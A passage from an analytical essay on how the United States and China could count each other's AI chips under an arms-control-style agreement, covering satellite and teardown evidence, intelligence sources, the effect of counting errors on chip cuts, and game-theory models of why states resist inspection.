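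A campus in Inner Mongolia shows how much uncertainty the second step adds. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* uses satellite images to date each building's construction and estimates the IT power of the four working buildings at 221 MW. Epoch assumes the chips are Ascend 910Cs. It also suggests that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may own them, but labels this speculative. The table shows what the same 221 MW could support with other chips. The H20 row scales down Epoch's power figures for Zhangbei. The H100 row uses Nvidia's figure of 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-chip server plus Epoch's 14 percent allowance for other equipment.

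| Chip installed | Power per chip, with overheads | Chips | H100e | H100e if IT power is wrong by a factor of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 1.38 kW | 160,000 | 123,000 | 88,000–172,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.79 kW | 280,000 | 42,000 | 30,000–59,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.45 kW | 152,000 | 152,000 | 109,000–213,000 |

An inspector who knew the chip model could estimate the site's computing power to within a factor of two, about as precisely as Epoch estimates most chip sales. An inspector who didn't know the model could only narrow it to between 30,000 and 213,000 H100 equivalents, a factor of seven. Assuming the chips were H20s would give the highest chip count and the lowest computing power. If that assumption were wrong, the inspector would overstate the site's total under a treaty that limited the number of chips, but understate it under one that limited computing power.

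Real sites differ just as much. Epoch AI thinks Zhangbei holds H20s and estimates its capacity at 32,000 H100e from 169 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry gives 199,000 H100e from 237 MW, which is six times the computing capacity from 40 percent more power.

If the guess about Ulanqab is right, this one campus holds about a quarter of all the 910Cs that Epoch estimates Huawei had made by the end of 2025. That is possible, but it is a lot for one customer at one site. Some of the halls may hold other chips or be partly empty, because cooling equipment shows only the maximum number of chips a building could run.

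Chinese project documents sometimes name the chips to be used. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes a Bloomberg investigation of projects, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, that local authorities had approved even though US rules barred the export of the chips they planned to use. *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the American intelligence company Strider and the think tank SCSP, identified 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres and more than 750 exaflops of projected capacity. Both investigations mostly cover plans, and developers may never have obtained the chips. But satellite analysts most need to know the chip model and the site, and some plans give both.

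### Taking purchased chips apart

The best public evidence about who makes Huawei's chips comes from laboratories that buy them and take them apart. Technicians open the package, photograph the dies and compare their layout and markings with known products. They can also slice through a die and measure the metal pitch (the distance from one wire to the next), which helps identify the manufacturing process.

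TechInsights announced in August 2025 that it had analysed the components of a Huawei 910C. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) later reported that multiple samples contained TSMC dies and Korean memory. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had examined in October 2024, not a more recent product. A recently assembled chip can contain a die that has been in storage for a year or more, so the finding was consistent with the use of stockpiled dies and did not show that new ones were still reaching Huawei.

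Laboratories can track SMIC's progress in the same way. In December 2025 TechInsights found that SMIC had made Huawei's new Kirin 9030 phone processor with an improved version of its process (Bloomberg, *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds*, 2025). Ahmad and Wagner measured a minimum metal pitch of 32.5 nanometres in the same processor (*Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, 2026). Such a measurement shows what SMIC can make, which a photograph of the fab cannot, but not how many chips it makes or what share of them work.

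One sample may also misrepresent the rest. Tom's Hardware's *SemiAnalysis opens its own chip teardown lab* reports that the Kirin 9030 Pro carried Samsung memory, but some 16 GB versions had memory from the Chinese maker CXMT. A laboratory that bought a single phone could have found one supplier's memory and missed the other's.

With enough samples, teardowns could help answer the question that divides estimates of Huawei's output, namely how many of its dies SMIC made. TechPowerUp quotes SemiAnalysis as saying that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired 910Bs and 910Cs and found TSMC dies in every one. If a laboratory picks *n* chips at random and finds no SMIC dies, the largest SMIC share it cannot rule out with 95 percent confidence is:

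largest share = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A sample of ten chips would be consistent with a SMIC share of up to 26 percent, and a sample of thirty with a share of up to 10 percent. The quotation does not give the number of chips. Foreign buyers also cannot sample at random, because they can buy only what dealers will sell them. Those chips may come from a few early batches, while Huawei could be sending SMIC-made chips to customers who never resell.

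Chinese laboratories can take Nvidia's chips apart just as easily, but they would learn less about production because Nvidia publishes its specifications and its foundry is publicly known.

### What American agencies can reach

American agencies have far better satellites than newspapers do, and they can intercept communications. In 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters and copied emails and source code. Similar access today might reveal production schedules. Huawei has had more than a decade to improve its defences, and no public evidence shows whether the agency still has access.

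Human sources are riskier. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012. The agency has presumably recruited others, but the losses must have set back its knowledge of China for years.

The United States has an unusual advantage in tracking Chinese chip production because so many of China's suppliers are American or allied companies. Koc and Hawkins (2024), in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor in Huawei's new premium smartphone*, reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that SMIC had used American equipment to make the chip. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, more than half of it from US companies. Like ASML, those companies probably know where many of their machines are, and American officials can ask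 them and often compel an answer.

The TSMC dies are a reason for some caution about how well this works. They came from a friendly company's factories, yet the shipments stopped only after a private laboratory took apart a 910B. American intelligence either missed the shipments or knew about them and could not or would not stop them. Agencies may see more inside a Chinese fab than they saw in Taiwan, but it would be odd to assume so.

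Jeffrey Kessler gave the only official American figure, 200,000 chips for 2025, without describing the evidence behind it. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk hopes that the government secretly maintains a credible estimate of China's computing power, but outsiders can't check whether it does. No published evidence shows that either country's agencies could count the other's chips to within, say, 5 percent.

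### What Chinese agencies can reach

China has its own reconnaissance satellites, and the commercial Jilin-1 fleet alone has more than a hundred. Some of these take images with pixels of about half a metre, sharp enough to identify the main features of a large data centre. Chinese analysts could also buy Western images through intermediaries or consult Epoch AI's free database.

Chinese analysts can learn much more from American paperwork than American analysts can from China's. Local governments in the United States often put permits online, including air quality permits that list the number and capacity of backup generators. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI found six sources for the power capacity of each building, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 MW. One of the site's developers had also published the number of chips.

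American citizens do some of the surveillance themselves. According to the Federation of American Scientists, opponents of Elon Musk's company xAI hired a plane in 2025 and photographed 35 gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, where it had permission for 15. The local utility had already published a map of the site's substations. A foreign analyst could follow the dispute online, but nobody is likely to photograph a Huawei plant from a chartered plane and publish the pictures.

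China also spies on the companies that design and make American chips:

- In 2020 the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC pleaded guilty in a US court to stealing trade secrets from the American memory maker Micron. Engineers had taken them from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary for a project with Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed firm. A US judge acquitted Jinhua itself in 2024.
- The Taiwanese security firm CyCraft reported in 2020 that hackers it linked to China had broken into at least seven Taiwanese chip companies and taken source code and chip designs.
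- In 2025 the American security firm Proofpoint described Chinese-aligned hackers who targeted Taiwanese chip companies and financial analysts who cover them.
- In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets that included details of Google's TPUs.

The thieves in these cases mostly wanted technology. None of the cases shows that Beijing has obtained a count of American chips, although a hacker inside a chipmaker's network could presumably see its shipments as well as its designs. The campaign against financial analysts comes closest to showing this, because analysts' files contain the sort of supply estimates that a count needs.

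Taiwan is a more important place for Beijing to watch than any site in the United States, because most American-designed chips are fabricated there. Chinese intelligence has worked against Taiwan for decades and faces no language barrier, but TSMC has strong commercial reasons to guard its customers' orders. A secret American government programme that bypassed public permits and ordinary company accounts would be hardest for Beijing to see, and no published case shows how well China could detect one.

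The public record does not support a ranking of the two countries' intelligence services. It contains more cases of Chinese spying than of American spying, partly because US prosecutors bring cases in open court, while American operations become public mainly through leaks and Chinese accusations. There is firmer evidence that China has the advantage in open sources and the United States in information from equipment suppliers.

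### Intelligence as one layer of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats national intelligence as one of six largely independent layers of verification. The others are security features built into chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, and interviews with staff. Each layer is meant to verify compliance on its own once fully developed, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. Baker and colleagues class satellite images as a supplement rather than a layer, because a determined state could hide a data centre from view.

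They focus mainly on how states use thousands of AI chips, not on how many chips factories produce. But they also aim to show that nobody is hiding a data centre or a large collection of chips, and a shared count needs the same assurance.

Intelligence gathering may work without the other side's consent, and it requires no new technology. But Baker and colleagues describe it as adversarial, hard for third parties to verify, and of unclear effectiveness. They would leave spying to national agencies, because states already spy on one another, while giving an international body that power would expose every member to a new risk. A third country with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States and China, on the theory that each has every reason to catch the other cheating. That theory is a better reason to believe that each side is looking hard than to believe its accusations,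 since a rival may also gain from a false one.

The layer depends on how difficult it is for large groups to keep a secret. Baker and colleagues note that OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of revealing a violation in a given year, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person who knows a secret has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it within a year, a secret shared by 1,000 people has a 63 percent chance of leaking that year, and one shared by 50 people has a 5 percent chance. A government can therefore protect its secrets by telling few people and watching them closely. AI may further reduce the number of people who need to know as it takes over engineering work.

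This argument fits secret data centres better than chip production. Builders, electricians and suppliers would all know that a secret data centre existed. Thousands of people work in a large fab, but making Ascend dies is their ordinary job, and they would see nothing wrong with it. If Beijing declared 1.1 million chips when factories had made 1.5 million, only the few people who compared the declaration with the production records would know. One of Baker and colleagues' proposals for whistleblower programmes would help by letting employees confidentially see some of what their employer had declared. A packaging manager who knew the plant's real output would then recognise a false figure.

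### Why secret evidence is hard to use

Suppose that American intelligence had intercepted a Huawei schedule showing those 1.5 million chips. If Washington quoted the figure to dispute a declaration, Huawei would investigate how the schedule had leaked. It might find the compromised account or the informant within days, and the United States would lose the source it needed to check later declarations. A vaguer complaint would protect the source, but Beijing could dismiss it as guesswork.

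Beijing could also call the schedule a forgery, and other governments could not check. They remember that in 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, played intercepted conversations and showed satellite images to the UN Security Council as evidence that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. Even a genuine document might backfire if the United States had hacked a company to get it, because China could turn the dispute into one about hacking.

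States sometimes share their intelligence. In February 1993 the United States let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) show its governing board satellite images of a suspected nuclear waste site in North Korea. The images persuaded the board to demand an inspection, but North Korea refused and weeks later announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

More often, a state can use secret intelligence to decide where to look, then make its case with evidence it can show. An agency that learns of a hidden data centre from an informant can buy a commercial satellite photograph of the building and ask about the cooling units. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA uses satellite images to check states' declarations and plan inspections, and Baker and colleagues say it has often learned of violations from national agencies. Wasil and colleagues also suggest that an AI agreement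 could include a promise, taken from the START nuclear treaties, not to interfere with the other side's monitoring. Hiding a building from satellites would then be a violation in itself.

Satellite photographs can reveal buildings, but if a declared plant made more chips than its government admitted, the photographs would show the same roof and lorries as if the reported figure were accurate. To challenge the figure openly, an accuser would need a supplier's records, a sample of chips large enough to support an estimate, or permission to go inside and count.

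## How counting errors change what an agreement delivers

Each government would probably miss some of the other's chips, however good the evidence. A 5 percent undercount hardly matters if both countries only stop adding to their stocks. But if they agree to give up 90 percent of their chips, the same undercount lets one of them keep nearly 50 percent more than intended.

### What a country keeps

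In an online discussion, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed a simple deal in which the United States and China each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reaches a certain level of capability. He thinks a well-run broader agreement would probably be better, because it would leave more chips for safety research and ordinary business. But inspectors can confirm that a chip has been destroyed far more easily than they can tell what a working chip is doing. They would still need to know how many chips each country had to begin with.

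Let *r* be the fraction of its counted chips that a country may keep, and *h* the fraction of its true stock that nobody has counted. The country keeps its allowance from the counted part and all of the uncounted part:

share of true stock kept = r(1 − h) + h

If *r* is 10 percent and *h* is 5 percent, the country keeps 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.05, or 14.5 percent, which is 45 percent more than intended. A commenter in Greenblatt's thread used the same example but added 5 to 10 and got 15 percent, or 50 percent more than intended. That is slightly too high, because the country is allowed a tenth of the 95 percent that inspectors counted, not a tenth of everything.

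If the deal lets each side keep half its chips, the same undercount leaves 52.5 percent, which is only 5 percent too much. The general rule is:

excess over the intended amount = h × (1 − r) ÷ r

| Share of counted chips kept | Share of true stock kept if 5% is uncounted | Excess | Largest uncounted share that holds the excess to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 76.25% | 1.7% | 30% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 5% | 10% |
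| 25% | 28.75% | 15% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 45% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 5.95% | 495% | 0.1% |

An overcount also causes problems. Suppose Washington overestimates China's stock by 5 percent and insists that China destroy 90 percent of the estimated number. China would have to destroy 94.5 percent of its real stock and would keep 5.5 percent, little more than half of what the deal promised. It would also have trouble proving that the extra chips in the estimate never existed.

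A poor estimate does not mean anyone is cheating, but a country would have an ordinary commercial reason to hide some chips. When a participant in one discussion thread suggested nuclear arms treaties as a model, another objected that surplus warheads add nothing to an economy, whereas even old chips can do useful civilian work.

If both countries hid the same share of their computing power, neither would gain on the other. But if each hid 5 percent and the agreement required a 90 percent cut, both would end up with 45 percent more computing power than they had agreed to keep. That would defeat much of the agreement's purpose if they were trying to slow AI development.

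### Could either side count to within 5 percent?

Greenblatt thinks intelligence agencies on each side could probably estimate the other's chip stock to within 5 percent without much difficulty, and that this would be enough for a minimal version of his deal. He doesn't expect countries to start actively hiding chips until late, so the normal records should exist. Governments could also prove their own totals during the negotiations.

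The commenter who gave the 15 percent figure thought this was plausible, even likely, but hard to be confident about. They cited a chart in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in which SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by 50 percent. They doubted that either country's agencies would do better than independent researchers in the next few years. They could also imagine China reasonably distrusting American chipmakers' records, and the US reasonably distrusting Chinese chipmakers' records, especially if negotiators were short of time.

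The 50 percent gap seems to be in H100-equivalents (H100e), because SemiAnalysis assumed a more powerful mix of chips. The two sources' chip counts differ by only 15 percent, so the size of the gap depends on the unit the treaty uses.

Other estimates are closer together. According to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped about 507,000 chips in 2024. That is 13 percent above Epoch AI's figure. The two estimates differ by less than 1 percent for 2025 and by 5 percent for both years combined. That would just about meet Greenblatt's standard if the estimates were independent, but Epoch relied on SemiAnalysis for its mix of chip models.

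The best reason to think an accurate count is possible is that a few companies own most of the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think a census of existing chips could fairly easily reach very high coverage, because most of the chips are in a limited number of large data centres and export controls already require companies to keep records. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* that five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that Google alone owns about a quarter.

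This works much better for the American stock than for the Chinese one. Because Epoch's range for smuggled chips is wide, China's total at the end of 2025 could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.8 million H100e. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records for diverted chips and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

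Active concealment has therefore already begun, though so far by smugglers hiding chips from Washington. Beijing could probably find most of those chips if it chose to. Greenblatt's 5 percent looks reachable for China if Beijing helps, but doubtful otherwise.

Records of who owns AI chips have gaps even outside China. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a company that owns them. (These figures are probably in H100 equivalents, since Epoch equates Google's quarter of the world total with 5 million H100s.) Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million with no known owner, which is 5 percent of the world total and nearly as many as Epoch attributes to China. Most of those chips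 are probably in ordinary use by companies that nobody has looked into, but a negotiator could not assume so.

Some plans require a better count than this. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a US-Chinese agreement that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan seeks declarations covering about 99 percent of global AI computing power, which the parties would still have to trust as a starting point. If only 1 percent went uncounted, a 90 percent cut to the declared computing power would leave 10.9 percent of the total instead of 10 percent, an excess that most negotiators could accept. But 1 percent of the world's stock is about 200,000 H100e.

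### Small errors in a large count

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 0.88 million H100e, about 3.8 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. A 4 percent error in the American count would be 920,000 H100e, more than Huawei's entire output for the year. A 15 percent error, the size of the gap between Epoch's Blackwell estimate and Nvidia's own figure, would be about 3.5 million H100e, or four years of Huawei's production at the 2026 rate.

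A 50 percent error in the count of Huawei's output would be 440,000 H100 equivalents, less than 2 percent of Nvidia's output. US production is easier to see, but the same percentage error could conceal 26 times as much computing power in the American count as in the Chinese one.

Whether the percentage or the amount matters depends on what the agreement is for. If each government mainly wants to avoid falling behind the other, it can compare percentages. If they have agreed that nobody should train an AI system above a certain size, they need to know whether the hidden chips are enough to train one that large.

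Koopmanschap and Barten list the training limits in four proposed agreements, which range from 10^24 to 10^27 calculations. The strictest is from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit calculations a second. Assuming that a training run achieves 40 percent of that, the time needed to reach a limit is:

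days = limit ÷ (hidden H100e × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 86,400)

If 1 percent of Huawei's 2026 output went uncounted, those 8,800 H100e could perform 10^24 calculations in about three days and 10^25 in a month, but would take nine years to perform 10^27. An uncounted 1 percent of Nvidia's output could perform 10^27 in about four months. A 1 percent error is therefore harmless in the Chinese count but serious in the American one under the loosest limit. It is serious in both counts under the strictest limit, regardless of the size of the American lead.

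Limits may also have to fall over time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities, so a hidden stock once too small to matter could become sufficient even if no one added a chip. A commenter on *AI 2040* worried about the extreme case, in which both governments know of a very efficient algorithm for superintelligence and either could run it secretly.

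A large hidden stock of chips still has to be housed somewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably pick out data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. They rely on a single image classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

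Hiding 4 percent of Nvidia's output in sites of 10,000 H100e each would take 92 buildings, while hiding a quarter of Huawei's would take 22. The United States would need more builders and operators to keep quiet, so its larger room for error would be harder to exploit in practice. This obstacle is shrinking as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, so within three years a building with the same power could hold roughly four times as much computing capacity.

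### When the American lead makes errors tolerable

An American official might reply that counting errors matter little because the United States is so far ahead. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei reaches only 6 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026. McGuire estimates about 4 percent, assuming Huawei makes 2 million chips this year, half a million more than Epoch expects. His estimate for 2027 is 2 percent. Epoch AI also tried a deliberately implausible case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese suppliers could provide it in 2028. Huawei's output is still only about 11 percent of Nvidia's in that case.

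The gap is smaller if one compares the chips the countries own instead of the chips their leading companies make. The five American companies in Epoch's data have at least 14 million H100e, nearly 13 times the 1.12 million attributed to China. If the Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, as its size suggests, adding Epoch's median estimate of them lowers the ratio to about 8 to 1.

American exports could shrink the US lead further. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the US rule issued in January could allow sales of up to a million advanced chips to China. If they were all H200s, which have the same processing power as H100s, they would add more to China's stock than Huawei will this year. IFP's earlier analysis estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much 2026-made computing power as China with no exports or smuggling, but little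 more than China in the worst case, where H200 sales were unrestricted. That case looks unlikely because Chinese companies have ordered few H200s so far. But the lead that is supposed to make Chinese opacity tolerable still depends partly on which chip sales Washington allows.

The type of agreement matters even more. Suppose for simplicity that the United States owns 23 million H100e and China 0.88 million, matching Nvidia's and Huawei's output for 2026. The table compares the effect of China hiding a quarter of its stock (0.22 million) with that of the United States hiding 5 percent of its own (1.15 million). The fixed ratio allows the United States 2 million H100e and China 0.5 million, and the equal ceiling allows each side 0.5 million.

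| Agreement | Intended US-to-China ratio | If only China hides chips | If only the US hides chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on current stocks | 26 to 1 | 26 to 1 | 26 to 1 |
| 50% cut | 26 to 1 | 21 to 1 | 27 to 1 |
| 90% cut | 26 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 38 to 1 |
| Fixed ratio | 4 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 6.3 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling | 1 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |

The official's argument is strongest for a freeze. Hiding existing chips does not give a country more of them, so errors in the starting count do not change the balance. Secret production could change it, but slowly. At Huawei's 2026 rate, China would need 25 years to close the gap in this example. Chinese factories could expand in that time, and Scher and colleagues worry that a country could build up its chip production under an agreement and then withdraw. Under a freeze, a poor count of old chips therefore matters much less than a poor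 view of the factories.

The argument also holds for proportional cuts, at least for a government that cares only about staying ahead. After a 90 percent cut, China would keep more than three times its allowance, but the United States would still have eight times as much as China. Beijing would see the same deal differently, because an undercount of American chips by just 5 percent would widen a gap that was already 26 to 1. China's extra chips would also matter if the cut was meant to prevent some kinds of training, because those 0.22 million H100e could still reach the loosest of the proposed limits in a little over four months.

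With a fixed ratio, the effect of a counting error depends on what ratio the negotiators choose and how they apply it. If they defined the American allowance as four times China's counted stock, every H100e that China hid would also lower that allowance by four H100e. The United States would then have a strong reason to worry about errors that it could ignore today.

An equal ceiling removes the US lead. If China hid a quarter of its stock and the United States hid nothing, China would have 44 percent more computing power than the United States. If the United States hid 5 percent and China hid nothing, China would have less than a third as much as the United States. For each side's hidden chips to stay below a tenth of the ceiling, inspectors could miss at most 5.7 percent of China's original stock and 0.2 percent of America's.

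## Why each side may refuse to be seen

A deep cut or an equal ceiling would fail if inspectors missed more than a small share of either country's chips. Outside estimates are not nearly accurate enough, so each government would have to let the other inspect its factories and records. Even a government that intended to comply might refuse, because inspectors who can confirm a count will usually also learn other things.

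### The tradeoff between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why a state so seldom lets a rival inspect its arms. Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could save money by negotiating the outcome they expect to reach anyway. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state could remove that fear by allowing inspections.

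In their model, a host can arm itself and a monitor wants to prevent that. Under a deal, the monitor makes concessions, the host doesn't arm, and both avoid the cost of an arms race or a war. If one leaves out the model's discount for future payoffs, a deal can deter cheating when:

S × (λ + τ × (1 − λ)) ≥ λ × G − k

The right side is the host's temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds, G is what the host gains from success compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is what the host risks. S is the value the deal creates, which the monitor can offer as a reward. The host loses it if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons become obvious, or if the attempt fails and the monitor detects it, which has probability τ.

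If S is 4, λ is 10 percent, G is 20 and k is 0.2, the monitor needs at least a 39 percent chance of detecting a failed attempt. If G rises to 30, the minimum rises to 67 percent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. They note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because cheating on a ban changes the balance of power more. For the same reason, a 90 percent cut in chips would need closer monitoring than a freeze.

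The second condition is the security requirement. Inspections may also show the monitor where the host is weak, and beyond some level of openness the monitor would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal. A deal with inspections is possible only if:

least openness that deters cheating ≤ most openness that is safe for the host

If the monitor's own spies and satellites already reveal enough to deter cheating, the two states can make a deal without inspections. If inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The obstacle is therefore that inspectors also learn other things, which the monitor can't convincingly promise not to use.

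In a chip count, each government would be both host and monitor. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

Arms control between the world wars gives the theory some support. The great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They failed to limit military aircraft, partly because factories that built airliners could switch to bombers. Britain opposed inspections because it feared they would expose how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If inspections had revealed the shortage, France might have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

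Open societies have also resisted inspection. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile facilities, then concluded that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987 only after they had narrowed the inspections. By then, Soviet leaders had also decided that their military objected more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country.

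The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share makes the tradeoff important, but it doesn't show how many of the failed negotiations would have succeeded without the tradeoff.

AI chips fall somewhere between battleships and aircraft in how easily outsiders can count them. The plants that make them are few, large and slow to build, but the chips are small and mostly civilian. SMIC, for example, makes phone processors as well as dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. To check how much of SMIC's output goes into AI chips, inspectors would need to see its production records, which contain its most valuable secrets.

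Coe and Vaynman also assume in their model that the monitor never accuses an honest host. They acknowledge that false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a host that expects punishment either way has less reason to comply. Published estimates of Huawei's output differ so much that false alarms would be a real danger.

### What an exact count could give away

Beijing has already seen how quickly Washington can use information about Huawei's supply chain to impose restrictions. The United States put a suspected intermediary on a trade blacklist within months after a laboratory found a TSMC die in a Huawei chip.

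Even a production total alone can expose suppliers. Epoch AI's estimates of stockpiled and smuggled memory imply that Huawei can make about 430,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. If Beijing honestly declared 500,000, the extra 70,000 chips would have needed 11.2 million gigabytes of memory, or about 700,000 stacks, at 160 gigabytes per working chip including packaging losses. American investigators would then know that they had probably missed a smuggler, and roughly how much memory it had supplied. Beijing could reveal less by declaring one figure in H100-equivalents for all its chips, but that would be harder for inspectors to check.

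Yield data would be even more sensitive. If Congress learned that SMIC's yields were poor and depended on foreign engineers servicing its machines, it would have a stronger reason to ban the servicing. The US could also use a list of suppliers to blacklist almost every company on it.

Technical details could also help a saboteur. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. Its designers had tailored it to the plant's equipment. Chip plants also depend on automated machinery, so Chinese officials have reason to worry about foreigners studying their plants.

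The United States would worry less about revealing its total output, since Nvidia and its suppliers already publish so much. It would want to keep secret who has the chips and where they are. A breakdown by customer could reveal how quickly one AI company was expanding, and a complete list of sites would show an enemy which buildings and substations to attack.

A very accurate declared total could expose secret government computing, because others could subtract the chips they already knew about. If outsiders could count 20 million H100e in commercial hands and Washington declared 20.3 million, Beijing would infer that the other 300,000 were somewhere else, perhaps with the military or intelligence agencies. Today's estimates are too rough for this, but a truthful American declaration would reveal more as the public count improved. Leaving military chips out of the declaration would protect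 the secret, but it would also create an obvious way to hide other chips by labeling them military.

American companies would have their own objections. Amodo proposes letting outsiders check a narrow set of claims while developers withhold their model weights, training data and customer data. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) makes a similar point about governments, which may reject chips that "call home" with details of what they are doing. A count would require far less information than those chips would send.

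Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky for a country if private firms own the sites and the press already reports on them. By that standard, the same inspection would be riskier for China than for the United States. The Soviet Union was in a similar position in 1955, when it refused President Eisenhower's offer of mutual surveillance flights.

### The bargaining value of doubt

A government may also value the uncertainty itself. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a big power that doesn't know whether a small one has advanced weapons. Some leaders of the big power would attack regardless and some never would. Opportunists would attack only if they thought the small power was probably unarmed. By refusing inspections, an unarmed state can frighten off some of the opportunists without paying for weapons. It has a reason to build them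 only if:

chance of attack × chance the programme succeeds × protection the weapons give > cost of the programme

If inspectors exposed every unarmed state, opportunists would attack those states more often. In the cases Baliga and Sjöström focus on, the small power would then always try to arm. When weapons are expensive enough, even the big power is better off not knowing whether the small power is armed, because that uncertainty makes the small power less likely to build them. When weapons are cheap, the small power will probably build them anyway, and opportunists prefer inspections.

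In the chip rivalry, tighter export controls would correspond to an attack, and a self-sufficient chip industry to the weapons. Washington can do more harm to China if China is running out of foreign memory chips than if it makes everything it needs, so Beijing gains by keeping Washington unsure which is true. Whether Washington also gains is less clear. Ambiguity helps the stronger side only if it leads the weaker side to invest less, and China reportedly wants to increase its advanced chip output fivefold in two years.

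A weak side may go further and exaggerate its strength. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his country's factories were turning out missiles like sausages, when it had very few that could reach the United States.

A side under sanctions may hide its success. Baliga and Sjöström quote a North Korean official who told visiting American scientists that reporting his country's weapons "may cause the U.S. to act against us". In their model, a state that reveals its weapons may also convince its rival that it is dangerous. Huawei faces a more practical risk, because unexpectedly high output would show American officials that their export controls had gaps.

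Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, considers a country with two enemies, one inclined to attack if the country is weak and the other if it is becoming strong. The country can do best by keeping its strength ambiguous, depending on how hawkish the enemies are and how good their intelligence is. Beijing faces something like this problem in Washington. A low production figure for Huawei would encourage officials who think the controls are working, while a high one would encourage those who want to tighten them. A high figure might also help Nvidia argue for more sales to China, so Beijing can't be sure which figure would serve it best.

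China's habit of announcing its national computing capacity but not Huawei's output fits this picture, although ordinary commercial secrecy could produce the same pattern.

The reason for the secrecy determines whether better inspections would help. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s although it had suspended its banned programmes by 1996. Baliga and Sjöström think Saddam Hussein was trying to deter his enemies by leaving them in doubt about his weapons. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that he feared the inspectors would help the United States overthrow him. They point out that most of the obstruction was at sites connected with his personal security, and that the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. If China fears what inspectors might learn besides its chip total, narrower inspections could satisfy it, but if it wants to keep the total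 uncertain, it will reject any inspection that confirms it.

### When secrecy backfires

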